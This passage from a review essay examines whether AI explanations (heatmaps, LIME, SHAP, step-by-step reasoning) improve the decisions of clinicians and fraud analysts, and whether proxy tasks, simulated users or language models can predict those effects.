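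On average, the geneticists rated the AI's probabilities as useful but the heatmaps and region scores as unhelpful. More than a third gave the heatmaps the lowest possible rating.

### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested three formats for a language model's diagnosis with 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases from a public medical quiz, for a total of 2,020 diagnoses. Each case consisted of a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and radiologists typed their diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. The language model was a version of GPT-4 from early 2024.

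| Group | Radiologists | Accuracy of the AI itself | Gain over no AI (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | – | – |
| Bare answer | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 30 | 65% for the first, 80% for all five | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

Radiologists who saw the reasoning did 7.2 percentage points better than those who saw the bare answer (0.3 to 14.2). The "bare" answer sometimes included a brief rationale, so the comparison group was not strictly prediction-only. The advantage was no longer significant after adjusting for the radiologists' experience and skills (p = 0.081).

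A more serious problem is that the AI's accuracy differed between formats. Asking a language model to reason step by step can change its answers, and here the model was right in 16 cases with that prompt instead of 15. Spitzer and colleagues defend this as realistic, because a hospital that switched to such a prompt would get both the reasoning and the better answers. That is a good argument for using the prompt, but the difference in accuracy makes it harder to tell whether reading the reasoning helped anyone.

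To separate these effects, the researchers looked only at cases where the AI's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in all formats, and found no significant benefit from reasoning. The published percentages fit a set of only eight cases, in which radiologists scored 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with the bare answer, 94.0% with reasoning and 95.8% with the ranked list. Scores this high left little room for improvement. A regression that used all the cases and adjusted for whether the AI was right found an advantage for reasoning, so it is still unclear whether reasoning helps.

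Radiologists followed the AI's wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time when it gave its reasoning and, averaging over the two kinds of wrong answer in the paper, 28.3% of the time when it didn't. These figures don't support Spitzer and colleagues' view that reasoning helped because it let radiologists check the AI's logic and reject its mistakes.

The same calculation for right diagnoses gives 92.4% with reasoning and 88.9% without. If we multiply these rates by the share of cases in which the AI was right, we get the share of all diagnoses that were correct because the radiologist and the AI agreed:

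- **With reasoning:** 0.80 × 92.4% = 73.9%
- **With the bare answer:** 0.75 × 88.9% = 66.7%

The total advantage of reasoning is 7.2 points. About 4 points come from the extra case that the AI got right and about 3 from radiologists following the AI's correct answers more often, while almost none come from radiologists catching more of its mistakes.

When the first diagnosis in the ranked list was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. The researchers suggest that a list of five possibilities seems complete, so people stop thinking of others, but they didn't test this, for example by varying the length of the list. They also suggest that lists might work better with a more accurate AI, which fits the high score in the eight cases above. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the ranking of the formats could differ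 with a current model. Even in this study, the AI alone did better than every group of radiologists.

### Why the results differ

The next table shows how each explanation changed decisions compared with showing the AI's answer alone. Positive numbers mean better decisions. The studies used different measures, so only large differences between rows are meaningful.

| Study | Explanation | Overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
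|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, standard model | Heatmap | +1.5 | – | – |
| Jabbour and colleagues, biased model | Heatmap | +2.3 | – | – |
| Senoner and colleagues | Heatmap | +4.7 | +9.7 | −6.9 |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2024 | Named features, outlines and confidence | +0.9 | about +2 | −4.8 |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2025 | Named features and outlines | +2.8 | – | – |
| Sümer and colleagues | Heatmap and region scores | −2.5 | −4.4 | +0.8 |
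| Spitzer and colleagues | Step-by-step reasoning | +7.2 | +3.5 | −2.1 |

In the studies where explanations helped and results were reported separately for right and wrong advice, the benefit came from cases where the advice was right. Explanations did not clearly help clinicians reject wrong advice in any of these studies.

The AI's error rate can therefore explain some of the disagreement. For the 2024 melanoma study, the rates of agreement suggest a gain of about 2 points when the AI was right and a loss of about 5 when it was wrong. The break-even accuracy would be roughly 73%, and the AI's accuracy was about 81%, so the benefit was small. In the lung-lesion study, the AI's accuracy was far above the break-even point of 42%. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases with correct advice, so it couldn't detect overreliance.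 The paper acknowledges this limit and calls for research on AI errors.

The type of explanation probably matters too, but few studies compared types directly. Spitzer and colleagues did, and so did the experiment with boxes and typical X-rays. Ud Din and colleagues describe a third experiment, in which counterfactuals did better than LIME and another heatmap method on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But those measures don't include diagnostic accuracy, and the participants were not medical experts. Comparing heatmaps in one study with named features in another gives much weaker evidence, because the doctors, diseases and AI also differ.

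An explanation can also help users catch one kind of error but not another. In interviews for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of tools that assess how far a cancer has spread, one type of explanation let users check individual lesions but not how the AI had used them to determine the cancer's stage, so a radiologist could confirm every highlighted lesion and still miss a wrong stage.

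The evidence on expertise is inconsistent. In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians with more experience examining skin under magnification gained slightly more from explanations (a correlation of 0.2), and those who rarely did such examinations had the largest decline. The 2025 study found no relationship, possibly because it measured experience in years rather than by how often people used the technique. In the experiment with boxes and typical X-rays, when the AI's advice was right, boxes helped radiologists only if the AI expressed low confidence and helped other physicians only if it expressed high confidence. I wouldn't put much weight on such a complicated pattern until another study replicates it.

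Sümer and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on case difficulty. The AI helped with obvious features but not subtle ones, with or without an explanation. The explanation group did worse than the other group on the subtle photographs, but the margin of error was large. Spitzer and colleagues split their cases into easier and harder halves and found a similar pattern across formats in both.

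Senoner and colleagues suggest another reason why Jabbour and colleagues found a smaller benefit. Clinicians in that study saw biased predictions alongside the standard ones, which may have lowered their trust in both. Researchers could test this by giving some clinicians only the standard model. But the difference between the studies may not be real, because the gains of 1.5 and 4.7 points both have wide margins of error.

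### From written cases to live care

All of these experiments gave clinicians a fixed amount of information and required an answer. Sümer and colleagues point out that in a real clinic, geneticists who doubted the AI would have looked for more information about the patient. Explanations could therefore be more useful than the experiment suggests. If an odd heatmap makes a doctor doubt the AI and order a genetic test, the test may reveal the mistake. In the experiment, doubt affected the results only if it immediately changed the answer.

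Other omissions could make explanations look better than they are. Participants had agreed to read AI advice and had no other patients waiting. The radiologists in the lung-lesion study typically took about ten seconds per X-ray, with or without heatmaps, but they only had to answer one question. A radiologist writing a full report also has to look for other findings and may not open a heatmap.

The mix of patients in a study also differs from that in a clinic. Most moles in a clinic are harmless, but half of the images in the 2025 melanoma study showed melanomas, and all the images came from moles that doctors had considered suspicious enough to remove and test. The dermatologists also had no information about the patients. Jabbour and colleagues came closer to practice by including symptoms and laboratory results, but clinicians reading a written case still can't examine the patient again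 or see how the patient responds to treatment.

There is much less evidence from live care. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* compared an AI with dermatologists on real patients at several German centres, and the AI performed better. But the study didn't test explanations or measure whether the AI changed the dermatologists' decisions.

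A more informative trial would give every doctor the AI's answer and add explanations for randomly chosen doctors or weeks. It would record how often doctors opened the explanations, which further tests they ordered, and the final diagnosis. It would need many patients, because the AI's mistakes may be rare and explanations probably have only a small effect in those cases.

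## Whether results on simple tasks predict results on real ones

A trial in live care would be slow and expensive, and it could compare only one or two kinds of explanation. Researchers could save a lot of effort by using cheaper tests on simple tasks to choose which kinds to try, if results on those tasks predict results on real ones well enough.

### The case for each kind of task

With a simple task, researchers can change one thing at a time. Baer and colleagues could move a heatmap sideways and leave everything else the same, which would be very hard to do in a working hospital. Simple tasks are also close to a best case for explanations, so researchers can use them to decide which methods to test with doctors. If volunteers with nothing else to do can't use a method, a busy doctor probably can't either.

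The opposing argument is that people behave differently in a real task. They can skip the explanation, and many will, because thinking takes effort. They may also have more to lose from a mistake, and they have knowledge of their own. A method could therefore fail on a simple task and still be useful in a real one. Highlighted words that barely help a volunteer predict a model's output might show a doctor that the model relied on something absurd. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, add that hardly anyone has to predict a model's output at work, and they doubt that this skill is either necessary or sufficient for making good decisions with a model's help.

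To settle this, researchers need to try the same explanations on both kinds of task, and few have done so.

### The same plates of food in two tasks

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested whether results on simple tasks predict results on real ones, using 24 photographs of food. For each plate, a simulated AI decided whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients, and it was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation showed four photographs of plates that the AI classed as similar. The other listed the main ingredients that the AI had identified, sometimes wrongly, as when it listed avocado and bacon for a plate of apples and beets.

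In the prediction task, 183 people saw the plate, its true fat content and an explanation, and predicted the AI's decision. In the decision task, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answer with explanations, 19 saw only its answer, and 18 worked without AI. Everyone who saw explanations got examples for half of the plates and ingredient lists for the other half.

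| | Predicting the AI | Deciding with its help |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the examples | 62% | 37% |
| Trusted the examples more | 58% | 35% |
| Correct on the AI's mistakes, with examples | 40% | 63% |
| Correct on the AI's mistakes, with lists | 41% | 48% |

The preference reversed between the tasks, and a difference this large is unlikely to arise by chance. Buçinca and colleagues think mental effort explains the reversal. In the prediction task, people had to work through every explanation, and most said the lists required more thought. In the decision task, they could accept the AI's answer without checking the list, and the list may have made the AI look competent.

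In a follow-up that fits this account, 11 people did the decision task while thinking aloud, and 8 preferred the examples, as people had in the prediction task. Having to talk may have made them read the explanations properly. But the group was small and mostly graduate students.

The accuracy results contradict each other less than the preferences do. Neither task showed a significant difference in overall accuracy between the two kinds of explanation. In the decision task, a difference appeared only when the AI was wrong, and each person saw three such cases with each kind of explanation. The 15-point gap therefore amounts to less than half a plate per person, although it was statistically significant (p = 0.01) in a test that compared each person with themselves.

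People's preferences in the prediction task were also a better guide than their preferences in the decision task. A designer who followed the prediction-task preferences would have chosen the examples, which helped people most when the AI was wrong, whereas one who followed the decision-task preferences would have chosen the lists. The study is therefore better evidence against relying on people's preferences than against prediction tasks. Apart from attention, the two tasks also differed in that only the prediction task showed the true fat content.

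Buçinca and colleagues also report that explanations improved decisions. People got 74% of the plates right with explanations and 68% with the AI's answer alone (F(1,2014) = 5.10, p = 0.02). Worryingly, the test appears to count every answer as independent, although one of the groups had only 19 people. The two groups had 84 people in total, who judged 24 plates each. That makes 2,016 answers, and subtracting one for each group gives the 2,014 in the test result.

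The design effect from the section on diagnosis studies shows how much this could matter. Suppose the correlation between answers from the same person is 0.05:

design effect = 1 + (24 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.15

corrected F = 5.10 / 2.15 = 2.4

The p-value then rises to about 0.13. This rough calculation is not in the paper, and the true correlation is unknown, but the result would stay significant only if the correlation were below about 0.013.

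Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and report, without giving figures, that the same main results were significant again. If the repeat found an equally large effect with as many people, the original and the repeat together would have a p-value of about 0.03, even after the correction. The benefit may well be real, but it is less certain than the published test suggests.

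### Two experiments with the same fraud analysts

Two other experiments kept the job and the people the same but made the test more realistic. An online retailer uses a model to score each purchase for fraud risk. The system automatically approves purchases with low scores and rejects those with high scores, and human analysts review most of the rest. All three analysts employed by the research team's partner took part in both experiments. The explanations listed the six features that had moved the score most, according to LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter (a method for models built from decision trees).

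*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) used a sample in which half of the purchases were fraudulent and measured accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues used the real fraud rate of 15%, let analysts pass suspicious purchases to a senior colleague as they would at work, and measured lost revenue. They also increased the sample from 200 or 300 purchases per condition to 500 and added two placebo explanations, one listing random features and the other listing meaningless ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

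| What analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Seconds per purchase, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
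| Details, score and random features | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| Details, score and meaningless features | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

In the first experiment, showing analysts the score made them less accurate, and adding explanations seemed to recover much of the loss. In the second, the score made them more accurate, and explanations slowed them down without improving accuracy further. Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that small design choices can reverse a result.

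That is true of the score but not of the explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the earlier gain from explanations as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that the gain over the score alone was not significant. So neither experiment found a reliable improvement from adding explanations to the score.

The measure of lost revenue is a clear improvement, though. With 15% fraud, an analyst who approved everything would be 85% accurate, better than the analysts were in any condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues instead assume that approving an honest purchase is worth four times its price, because the customer will probably return. Rejecting one by mistake costs 0.8 times its price on average, and approving a fraud costs three times its price:

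revenue lost = (0.8 × honest purchases rejected + 3 × frauds approved) / (4 × all honest purchases)

All the amounts are in dollars. If frauds and honest purchases had the same average price, approving every purchase would lose about 13% of the possible revenue, which is worse than any condition in the table. The methods also rank differently by revenue than by accuracy. Analysts using LIME had the highest accuracy but lost the most revenue, though these differences could be due to chance.

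The weights are partly guesses, however. The researchers had no data on how often customers pay another way after a purchase is rejected, so they assumed it was half the time. They also chose the weights after the experiment, in consultation with the analysts, though choosing them beforehand would have been safer.

The speed results depend on a similar assumption, that each purchase passed to a senior colleague counts as correct but adds ten minutes. The score reduced the share of such purchases from 5.9% to 2.2%, which alone accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. The delay from explanations depends less on this assumption, because most of the 16 seconds added by SHAP and the 14 added by TreeInterpreter came from the analysts themselves working more slowly.

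The analysts felt sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone and 27% to 36% of the time with real explanations. They rated the information much worse when the features were random or meaningless. They could evidently tell good explanations from bad ones, but their decisions were about equally good with either.

It is hard to say which change made the score look helpful in the second experiment. The new measure can't be the reason, because accuracy shows the same reversal. But the fraud rate, the analysts' options and the sample size all changed together, and the analysts were doing the experiment for the second time. In both experiments, they saw the conditions in a fixed order, with explanations after the score, so practice could have affected the comparisons. To isolate the cause, researchers would have to change one factor at a time, such as the fraud rate.

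### Do computed scores predict human results?

Tests without people could be an even less reliable guide to real tasks than simple tasks with people are. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 volunteers whether an image classifier's labels were right. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence, and most also saw an explanation. One explanation was a placebo heatmap that highlighted the most eye-catching object without using the classifier.

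| Explanation | Accuracy, varied photographs | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None (confidence only) | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Heatmap from extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Showing similar images ranked first among the explanation methods for varied photographs and nearly last for dog breeds. Most people know what a cauldron looks like, so they can see whether the examples match. But if they can't tell two breeds apart, similar images may just persuade them that the label is right.

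The ranking of methods for dogs also depends on the mix of images. Two-thirds of the labels in the experiment were wrong, half of them because the researchers had altered the images to fool the classifier. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered images and weighted the rest by how often they would normally occur, showing people similar images ranked first for dogs too, with 82.9%. The classifier alone, with a confidence cut-off, scored 81.1%. The same answers can therefore put a method near the top or the bottom of the ranking.

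They then checked whether heatmaps with better computed scores led to better human decisions. The scores measured how well a heatmap matched the object's location as marked by people. For Grad-CAM on varied photographs, the scores' correlations with human accuracy were 0.15 to 0.22. For the other three combinations of heatmap and dataset, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

These correlations may understate the connection. They cover only images that the classifier got right, and sometimes only two people judged an image with a given explanation, so the human results are very noisy. An explanation can also locate the object without being faithful to the classifier.

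An experiment with 11 machine-learning researchers on the varied photographs gave the simple test some support. Those who saw similar images were right 76.7% of the time, compared with 68.0% for those who saw Grad-CAM, so the order was the same as for volunteers. But each group had only five or six people.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) looked at faithfulness more directly in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, which reports experiments with 1,150 people. The experiments included the husky-or-wolf classifier described earlier. Participants studied photographs with the classifier's outputs and heatmaps, then predicted its outputs for new photographs without heatmaps, so they could not simply read the prediction off a heatmap. The researchers divided each group's accuracy by that of people who had never seen heatmaps, so a score above 1 means the heatmaps helped.

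Grad-CAM scored 1.34 on the test with huskies and wolves, the highest of six methods. It scored 1.10 when people had to learn how a classifier sorted leaves, and 0.90, the lowest of the six, on a set of photographs where half of the classifier's answers were wrong. All three tests were prediction tasks, so a method's usefulness can vary between tasks of the same kind.

The husky classifier relied on the background, and a heatmap is good at drawing attention to the snow. It helps less when people need to know what the classifier detected in a region, which may be why no method improved predictions for the third set. The differences between methods on that set were small, and each group had about 30 people, so the exact ranking is unreliable.

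Colin and colleagues found that none of the usual faithfulness scores predicted when a method would help people. But they compared only six methods, and a correlation across six points has to be above 0.8 to be statistically significant, so they could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared LIME, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation in a study with 166 participants. They evaluated the methods by participants' ratings, participants' performance and computed scores, and the best method depended on which measure they used.

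None of these studies shows that faithfulness is irrelevant to users, because the heatmaps they compared also differed in other ways. When Baer and colleagues varied only correctness, people did worse with the less correct heatmaps. Large errors can hurt people's performance, but a slightly better faithfulness score is little reason to expect them to do better.

### Algorithms in place of participants

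Another option is to simulate the participants. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) do this with a method called SimEvals, described in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*. They collect many examples of what a participant would see, such as a person's income record with a SHAP explanation, and label each with the right answer to the question the participant would be asked. For each kind of explanation, they train a separate algorithm on some of the examples and test it on the rest. If the algorithm does much better with one kind, that kind probably contains more usable information for the task.

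The researchers checked this against people on three tasks. The first was forward simulation, for which they used Hase and Bansal's results. For the second, participants had to say whether the model's output would rise if one feature increased. For the third, participants had to say whether some people's ages in the training data had been wrongly replaced with the average age. The researchers ran new experiments for the last two tasks, with 20 online workers for each kind of explanation.

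| Task | Explanation | Algorithm | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors (simple rules) | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| | None | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| Predict the effect of a change | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| | GAM (a separate curve for each feature) | 53.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 55.6% | 48.6% |
| Detect corrupted data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
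| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | None (predictions only) | 67.3% | 40.7% |

For the first two tasks, the table shows results for algorithms trained on 16 examples, about as many as people had. The large differences between methods were similar for algorithms and people. For example, in both cases LIME was clearly best for predicting the effect of a change, and SHAP and GAM were clearly best for detecting corrupted data. LIME's rank changed with the task, so a single ranking of methods for all purposes makes little sense.

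The simulation also helped design one of the experiments. The algorithm detected corrupted data 63% of the time with SHAP explanations of a single person's record, and almost every time with explanations of 100 records. The researchers therefore showed people 1,000 records at once, as scatter plots. Without the simulation, they might have tested people on too few records and wrongly concluded that SHAP was useless for the task.

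With SHAP, the SimEvals algorithm detected corrupted data perfectly, but people were right only about two-thirds of the time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this gap and advise using SimEvals only to choose candidates for a real experiment. The algorithm processes every number without lapses in attention, but it has no background knowledge, so it can't detect that an explanation is absurd. This makes it a reasonable filter for prediction tasks, but it could reject an explanation that would help an expert spot mistakes.

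The choice of algorithm also matters. Guo and colleagues proved that an ideal reasoner who already knew how inputs and predictions relate to the right answer would gain nothing from an explanation. SimEvals therefore measure how much an explanation helps a particular, limited learner, whose limits may differ from a person's.

### Simulating the fraud analysts

A real job is a harder test for simulated users. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, trained algorithms on 1,000 purchases from the fraud study and tested them on 500 that the analysts had judged. The share of revenue lost was:

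| Information | Fraud model alone | Simulated analyst | Real analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, no explanation | 13.3% | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| LIME | 16.4% | 10.3% | 11.6% |
| SHAP | 10.9% | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| TreeInterpreter | 10.2% | 7.1% | 10.0% |

The researchers found no significant differences between explanations, either for the simulated analysts or for the real ones. They conclude that the simulation supports the earlier result and could have saved the cost of testing these three methods on people.

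Both results are inconclusive, so their agreement is weak evidence that one predicts the other. Given the published margins of error, TreeInterpreter might have reduced the real analysts' losses by about 2 percentage points or increased them by almost 4. The methods also ranked differently, since the simulated analyst did best with TreeInterpreter and the real analysts did best with no explanation.

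The rows differ partly because each condition used different purchases. The fraud model alone lost the most on the purchases in the LIME condition, so these were probably harder. In every condition, the simulated analyst reduced losses by 26% to 37% compared with the model alone, which fits the idea that none of the explanations added much.

The simulation also reproduced individual decisions poorly. It predicted which purchases the analysts would call fraudulent about as well as the original fraud score did. The researchers therefore learned little about how real analysts used explanations by showing them to the simulated analyst.

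Martin and colleagues found a more promising use for the simulation. They removed the full list of 112 purchase details and left only the score and the six features in the explanation. Losses barely changed with TreeInterpreter (7.2%, up from 7.1%) but rose to 15.2% with LIME. Analysts might therefore save time by reading a TreeInterpreter summary instead of the whole record. But interviews with the analysts gave mixed support for this, and the study did not show that it would work with people.

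### Copying how people reason

A simulated user would be more realistic if it made the same mistakes as people. In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) first asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting a model's outputs, such as whether it would rate a wine as high or low quality. Each case had five features. Some students saw how important each feature was, and some also saw which answer it favoured.

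The researchers identified four strategies and turned each into a computer model:

- **Fixed features:** watch the few features that usually separate the two answers, and ignore the explanation.
- **Highlighted features:** recall earlier cases with similar values for the features that matter most in this case.
- **Adding up:** add the evidence for each answer and choose the larger total.
- **Importance patterns:** look only at which features are important, and ignore their values.

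The last strategy usually works badly, because knowing that alcohol is important doesn't reveal whether the wine has a lot of it.

The models for recalling earlier cases simulate imperfect memory. The weight of a remembered case is e^(−αd)/√t, where d is how different it is from the current case, t is how long ago the person saw it, and α controls how much differences matter. Of two equally similar cases, one seen four times as long ago counts half as much. If cases labelled "high quality" have a total weight of 3 and the others have a total of 1, the simulated person answers "high quality" with a probability of 75%. Cases that have faded too much are ignored.

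To check the models, Rawshan and colleagues collected answers online from 335 people, after excluding 165 who failed a comprehension test. They found the strategy and memory settings that best fitted each session, then created virtual participants with the same mix. The average accuracy of these virtual participants had a correlation of 0.988 with that of real people. CoAX also fitted individual answers more closely than three ordinary machine-learning models.

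The virtual participants got their strategies and settings from the same people whose results they reproduced, so the match doesn't show that CoAX can predict new results. A stronger test would be to fit CoAX to people who use one kind of explanation, then predict how other people do with a kind that the researchers haven't tried.

CoAX is also more flexible than the competing models, which makes a close fit easier. On a measure that penalizes this flexibility, CoAX did slightly better for people who saw no explanation or only the importance of features. For people who also saw which answer each feature favoured, a small neural network did better (21.3 versus 25.7 for CoAX; lower is better). The claim that CoAX fits people better is therefore weakest for the most informative explanation.

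The strategies are still useful because they suggest why an explanation fails. When explanations showed only importance, the researchers classified people as ignoring the explanation in 22% to 35% of sessions. When the explanation also showed direction, everyone seemed to add up the evidence, except those whose answers were best described as random. A designer could therefore show direction, a change that SimEvals alone would not have suggested. But the strategies come from students predicting a model with five features, and fraud analysts with 112 features and a queue of purchases may reason differently.

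The main limit of CoAX, like that of the prediction task it imitates, is that it can't show whether people would read the explanation when they don't have to. Rawshan and colleagues suggest extending CoAX to real decisions, but they haven't tested this, and they say conclusions still require real participants.

### Language models as participants

Language models could be a more flexible substitute, since they can read the same instructions as a person and answer almost any question. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes early experiments in which the models' answers were surprisingly humanlike. It concludes that simulated users can't yet replace people, partly because human biases affect decisions. Rawshan and colleagues mention work from 2024 that used language models to estimate how helpful people would find an explanation. These estimates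 replace people's ratings, which are themselves a poor guide to performance.

Today's models are far more capable, but this doesn't necessarily make them better stand-ins for human volunteers. In Hong and Roth's experiment, explanations helped a weaker AI judge about twice as much as a stronger one, so a researcher could measure a large or a small benefit just by choosing a different judge. A model that solves the task easily will also have little need for the explanation, which a volunteer may depend on completely.

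A convincing test of whether a language model can simulate people would give the model and a group of people the same cases, with several kinds of explanation, and compare how much each kind changes their answers. It would have to include wrong AI answers with persuasive explanations. If people accept those answers and the language model rejects them, researchers who rely on the simulation will miss the failure they most need to find.
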